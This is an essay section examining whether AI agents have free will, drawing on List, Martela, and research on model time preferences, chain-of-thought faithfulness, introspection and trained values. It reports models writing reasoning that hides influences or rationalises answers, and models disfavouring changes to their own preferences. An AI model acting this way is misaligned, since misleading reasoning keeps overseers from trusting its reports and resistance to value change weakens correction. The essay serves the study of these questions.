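
List's example of causal control is a committee member who raises his arm to vote. His intention makes the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention. The exact state of his neurons doesn't make the difference, because he would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired slightly later.

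The condition about alternatives seems to conflict with determinism, and a computer program may well be deterministic. List answers that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose a thousand arrangements of the woman's neurons would all count as wanting the larger sum, trusting the payer and not having decided yet. If determinism is true, each arrangement leads to exactly one act, but perhaps 990 lead her to wait and ten lead her to take the 50 dollars. Given only what she believes and wants, both acts are possible, and List thinks this is the kind of possibility that matters for choice.

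An incompatibilist will reply that the woman is in only one of the thousand arrangements, and that arrangement allows only one act. List can answer that this describes her neurons, and that neurons don't have options. But even a roulette wheel has many possible results in this sense if we describe it only as spinning fast. List's account can exclude the wheel only because the wheel has no goals and no control, so the account must rely mostly on those two conditions to distinguish agents from things that don't choose.

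### Applying the checklist

The waiting device is an easy case because its two-part rule explains everything it does more simply than saying that it wants money and believes seven days is too long to wait. List says the same of a thermostat, and he denies free will to any system that we can explain just as well without treating it as a chooser.

List's treatment of a chess program is less convincing. The program considers the legal moves, scores them and plays the best one. List thinks we could equally well describe it as a function that takes each board position to the next, with no mention of choice. But nobody could write that function out position by position. The short way to state it is that the program plays whichever move scores best, and List notes that someone might object that this brings choice back in. He also accepts that an AI system could count as choosing if it were too complex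 for us to explain in any other way, and a strong chess program is already that complex to its human opponent. Orseau and colleagues similarly concluded that the simplest description of AlphaGo is that it is trying to win.

A language-model agent has a better claim to making choices than the chess program because its goals and information explain much more of its behaviour. If it cancels the woman's train ticket after reading about the bankruptcy, "it thinks the trip is now pointless" is a useful explanation, and nobody could extract a comparable one from the billions of numbers inside the model.

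Sceptics say that a language model has no stable beliefs, since it may answer the same question differently for different users. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text might still develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models' internal activity encodes where places are and when events happened. This finding makes it harder to dismiss all talk of beliefs as a figure of speech, although a model that encodes where Berlin is doesn't necessarily use that information when it acts.

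Another worry is that these systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. This answer seems good enough, because if the woman woke only when an offer arrived, she could still choose what to do about it.

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applied the checklist to Voyager, an agent that uses the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. Voyager proposes its own next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, writes a short program to carry it out, checks the result and saves the programs that work. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks both seem to meet all three conditions, and that we need to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.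 He calls this functional free will and doesn't claim it is free will in a deeper sense.

The drone adds little to the argument, because an author can give an imaginary machine whatever abilities the checklist requires. Voyager is a better example. Saying that it is looking for iron because it needs a better pickaxe helps an observer predict where it will go. Voyager also sets its own tasks, but its designers instructed it to discover as many different things as possible, and it never considers whether this is worth doing, so it is at most a very resourceful wanton.

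An earlier test, from *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024), was too weak to show that language models respond to reasons. Porter gave models moral dilemmas, then added a personal relationship or social pressure and prompted them to reconsider. The models adjusted their answers, and Porter took this as evidence of responsiveness to reasons and a form of free will. Porter said that unchanged decisions would have falsified the hypothesis. But a system's behavior can also change because of something that isn't a reason, such as coffee spilled into the waiting device. A model that gives way whenever a user sounds doubtful would pass this test without understanding any new reason.

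### Objections to the checklist

Some readers will think List's conditions admit far too much, since he accepts that companies and other organised groups can meet them. He doesn't see this as a problem, because economists routinely explain what firms do by their aims and options. But few people who ask whether the woman has free will have in mind something a company could also have.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "agent" should mean. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier wants to restrict it to systems that things can be "up to". When the woman weighs her offer, it is up to her whether she waits. We might say it is up to the agent which payer it answers first. But if its instructions require it always to prefer the larger sum, the important question was up to whoever wrote the instructions.

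A different objection is that a useful description may still be false. Sailors may find it useful to say that the wind wants to push them onto the rocks, but the wind wants nothing. Dennett would answer that physics predicts almost everything about the wind better than this description does. The lookup table is a harder case for him, because we could predict everything it does by treating it as the woman. Under List's more cautious reading, we could accept that the table looks like an agent and then open it and discover that it isn't one. We can also use List's condition about control as a test. If a system acts on a belief, then changing the belief should change the act, and changing something irrelevant shouldn't.

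Many people would add that a real chooser has to be conscious, meaning that it has experiences. List treats consciousness and free will as separate. He notes that many philosophers think we can coherently imagine a "zombie" that acts exactly as we do but experiences nothing. On his definition, a zombie could have free will, but a being that had experiences and never did anything would not.

Experiments suggest that most people don't neatly separate free will from consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List by two researchers at Sharif University of Technology, cites work by Shepherd (2015) in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. It also cites Nahmias and colleagues (2019), who traced this link to emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. These results show what people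 mean by "free will", or at least when they are willing to use the words, but they can't show whether people are right to think that choosing requires feeling.

A better argument that consciousness is necessary starts from caring. If caring about a motive means minding its loss, and minding is a feeling, then a system without feelings can't endorse a motive in Frankfurt's full sense. But a system might still consider alternatives and respond to reasons without caring, so this argument only shows that consciousness may be necessary for part of what the woman does.

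The Sharif researchers develop this idea into a three-level scale. A system with functional autonomy pursues fixed ends flexibly, without people directing it from moment to moment. A system with strong free will can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which they think requires consciousness and emotions. A morally responsible system can also respond to norms and reflect on reasons. They place every present AI system on the lowest level and say that List mistakes this level for free will.

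Their most useful contribution is to ask whether a system can revise its ultimate goals, a question missing from List's checklist. Voyager can't, which is a serious limitation. But we could test for this ability without knowing whether a system is conscious, so it would be better to treat goal revision and consciousness as separate requirements.

Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They follow Kane in objecting that a goal written by a developer doesn't originate in the system, but the woman's first goals didn't originate in her either. They also say that List treats beliefs and goals as convenient summaries that cause nothing. This seems to misread him, because his causal control condition requires such states to make a difference to what a system does.

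They also worry that companies will avoid blame by claiming that "the system decided, not us". This worry is reasonable. Aalto University's article suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, though Martela is more careful in ZME Science's interview *Does AI have free will?*. He compares a drone to a dog that attacks a child. We may blame the dog and train it, but the owner is still responsible. List avoids the problem by treating free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires an ability to think about right and wrong. But the danger that people will misuse a claim isn't evidence that it is false.

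### Choices about delay

Several groups have asked language models the kind of question that Ainslie asks his audiences, and have gotten conflicting results. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), the models chose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. All of them discounted later money more steeply than people do.

Two years later, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and fitted the hyperbolic formula to the answers. The models' values of k were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. With delay measured in days, someone with a k of 0.013 values 100 dollars in about 77 days as much as 50 dollars now, while for a model with a k of 0.005 the delay would be 200 days. The woman's k of 0.5, which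 made her change of mind easy to see within a week, is far higher than either. The two studies used different models and different questions, so models may have become more patient, or the result may depend on how the questions are asked. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their reasoning first, a smaller model leaned further towards immediate rewards and a larger one became more patient.

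Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how the value that models place on money falls with delay. They offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and a sum from 500 to 30,000 dollars after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to 1,000 dollars now. A sum of 2,000 dollars, for example, would mean that the delay halved the money's value. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, fitted a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger.

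Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve, and such models may be common. Anyone with a sensible attitude to delay should be more willing to wait when the later reward is larger or comes sooner. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested didn't show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. The waiting device does show it, because a larger later sum or a shorter delay never makes the device less likely to wait.

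Even GPT-4o's neat curve is weak evidence that it faces anything like the woman's temptation. The model received no money and did not wait through the delays the questions described. Language models learn from text that contains many human decisions about money and explanations of hyperbolic discounting. A model could reproduce the human curve from that text alone, without being tempted.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model's explanation of its own choices. The model preferred slightly less money in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched when the sooner amount fell to 16 cents. When the experimenters asked why, its explanation was that the extra four cents now outweighed the longer wait, and that this reflected a common pattern in which people discount hyperbolically. This is a reasonable summary of the research on people,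 but a strange reason to give for one's own choice. A person would be more likely to mention something they needed the money for. But people also explain their choices with general theories, as the stocking shoppers did, so the model's use of one doesn't show that it made no choice.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues devised a better test of planning by adding a deadline. Their 960 prompts offered 20,000 dollars in six months or at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. If the money is needed within one to five years, only the smaller sum can arrive in time. With such a deadline, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, selected the larger sum about half the time. Its answer depended on the order in which the prompt listed the options, so it wasn't simply unsure.

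This dependence on order creates a problem for List's account of alternatives. The model selects different options under different orders, though its beliefs and goals could be the same in both cases. Both options therefore seem possible for it in List's sense, but few people would call this freedom. List can reply that the model lacks control, because the order made the difference rather than its beliefs and goals. That is a good reply, but it means we can't credit a model with choosing until we have ruled out influences of this kind.

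Of the 30 models compared, only frontier ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models, scored 95 to 100 percent at choosing the option that could meet the deadline. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. An engineer could make the waiting device pass the same prompts by changing its seven-day limit to five years, but it too would fail once the deadline was long enough for the larger sum to arrive. A high score therefore means much more if the system still scores well when the problem changes.

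Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside Qwen3-4B that distinguished short-term from long-term answers. When they artificially added this pattern while the model was working, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. Something inside the model therefore seems to act as a preference about time and help produce its answers, which is the kind of evidence List's third condition requires. But this was one small model, and its text got worse when the researchers added the pattern too strongly.

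### Whether the written reasons produce the answer

Many language models write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps produce the answer, we can watch a model respond to reasons. But a model might also reach its answer some other way and write steps that merely support it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the evidence that this happens. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a question, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues then cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task, so the written steps seem to influence the answer substantially in some cases and very little in others.

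Newer models learn through training to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two of them by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

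Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, so Claude's low figure isn't typical of all reasoning models. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) or to the user's opinion (53.9 percent). These figures are rough because it is hard to say what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

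A model can respond to reasons even when it fails to mention a hint. If a professor says that the answer is C, that is some evidence for C, and a sensible student might change her answer because of it. If she then writes a proof that leaves the professor out, she has responded to a reason but given a misleading account of why she changed her answer. Huck Finn also responds to a reason that he would not give if someone asked. The hint experiments are therefore better evidence about how well models report what moves them than about whether reasons move them.

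Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give a clearer case of an influence that isn't a reason. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash said no to the first question 198 times out of 200, often pointing out that the places are in different hemispheres. It also said no to the reversed question 126 times out of 200. In one of these answers, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

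The order in which two places are named is no evidence that either is further south. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs that the leaning towards yes or no was partly present in the models' internal activity before they began to reason, which suggests that some of the arguments were rationalisations. They haven't ruled out that rewording a question instead leads a model to recall different facts. The problem was also rare in the better models. It affected 13 percent of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only two pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limited amount of reasoning. With a much larger allowance, Claude did slightly worse, partly because it made up reasons for answering questions that it had previously declined.

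So present models respond to a wide range of reasons, and the best of them do so in a fairly regular pattern, which is most of what Fischer and Ravizza mean by receptivity. The models' written explanations are poorer evidence of this than their answers. A model trained on millions of well-argued human texts and rewarded for convincing answers will usually write a convincing argument, whether or not that argument produced its answer. To find out which considerations affect the answer, we have to change them one at a time and see whether the answer changes, as we did with the payer's bankruptcy.

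### Noticing one's own states

Reflection requires a system to detect something about itself. Testing this by conversation is hard because language models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life and could imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to avoid this problem. He recorded the internal activity associated with a particular concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated task, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the answer.

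Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials when Lindsey added it at the most favourable strength and place. It almost never reported one when he had added none. A model that had only learned to sound introspective would have had no way to identify the concept. Lindsey still describes the ability as highly unreliable and doesn't claim that it involves consciousness.

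Another of his experiments bears more directly on whether an agent owns its act. He inserted an unrelated word into the model's answer, as though the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and explained why it had said it. Its answers seem to have drawn on something about its own earlier state, and not just the text in front of it. The model also accepted a planted intention as its own, much as the brainwashed dog-walker would.

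Critics doubt how much such results show. Siyuan Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system introspects only if it can learn about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort. They asked language models about a setting that controls how random their text is. The models could sometimes infer the setting from what they had written, but another model reading the same text could do this too. Lindsey's experiments are less open to this criticism, because the added concept wasn't in the text. Ely Hahami and colleagues reported later in 2025 that a much smaller model could also name added concepts about a fifth of the time, but did badly when the researchers asked in slightly different ways. This ability is probably narrower than the word "introspection" suggests.

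Noticing a state is also only part of what Frankfurt and Watson require. A thermometer that could detect its own faults still wouldn't have a view on whether it should measure temperature. The woman notices that she wants the cash tonight and then asks whether to act on that desire. Lindsey's results suggest that some models can occasionally do something like this noticing, but they don't show whether a model can use what it notices to govern its motives.

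### Endorsing values that came from training

A person's endorsement of a value means little if she says the opposite the next day. Mazeika and colleagues tested how consistent language models' preferences are by having 23 models compare pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. Larger models were more consistent. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, fell below 1 percent for the largest models. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

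These preferences are partly averages. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always selected the first option would count as indifferent. This is a sensible way to remove an irrelevant influence, but the woman's agent would have to act on one wording of one offer, and its selection might then depend on the order of the options.

A model's stated values can also conflict with its selections. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's comparisons that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model, when asked directly, may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Watson might count the denial as the model's real view, since the model would defend it. But if the belief in equality never influenced the model's comparisons, it would be as idle as the waiting device's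 first "approved" mark.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Larger models rated reversals of their strong preferences more negatively. This resembles caring in Frankfurt's sense, but the models were only comparing descriptions. People who write about losing their deepest convictions usually treat it as a loss, and a model could have learned this attitude from them. The preferences were also fairly easy to change. After the researchers trained a small model on the judgments of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

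Some developers want more from their models than consistency. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and character it hopes Claude will have, and it also uses the document in training. Anthropic explains its reasons for much of what it asks, and it hopes that Claude will, after careful reflection, endorse these values as its own. It compares Claude to people, whose characters also come from somewhere.

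Anthropic also acknowledges that training on the document affects whether Claude endorses it, so it doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that Anthropic got the values right. For the same reason, the agreement is weak evidence that Claude has endorsed anything in Frankfurt's or Watson's sense. A model that had only learned to say it agreed would give the same answer as one that had examined the values and found them good.

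We could learn more from disagreement. If a model rejected one of the values for a reason it hadn't met in training, kept to its objection when the question was reworded, and acted differently as a result, it would be hard to explain this as imitated agreement. Even then, the model might be objecting only to sound thoughtful, having learned that thoughtful people sometimes object. Its objection would therefore have to depend on the reason, so that the model withdrew it when someone showed that the reason was mistaken but not when someone merely insisted.

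The woman's friend could ask the agent what all this saving is for, and it would answer immediately, probably better than the woman could. The friend would have more reason to take the answer seriously if she pointed out what was wrong with it and the agent took the 50 dollars the following Monday without further instruction.
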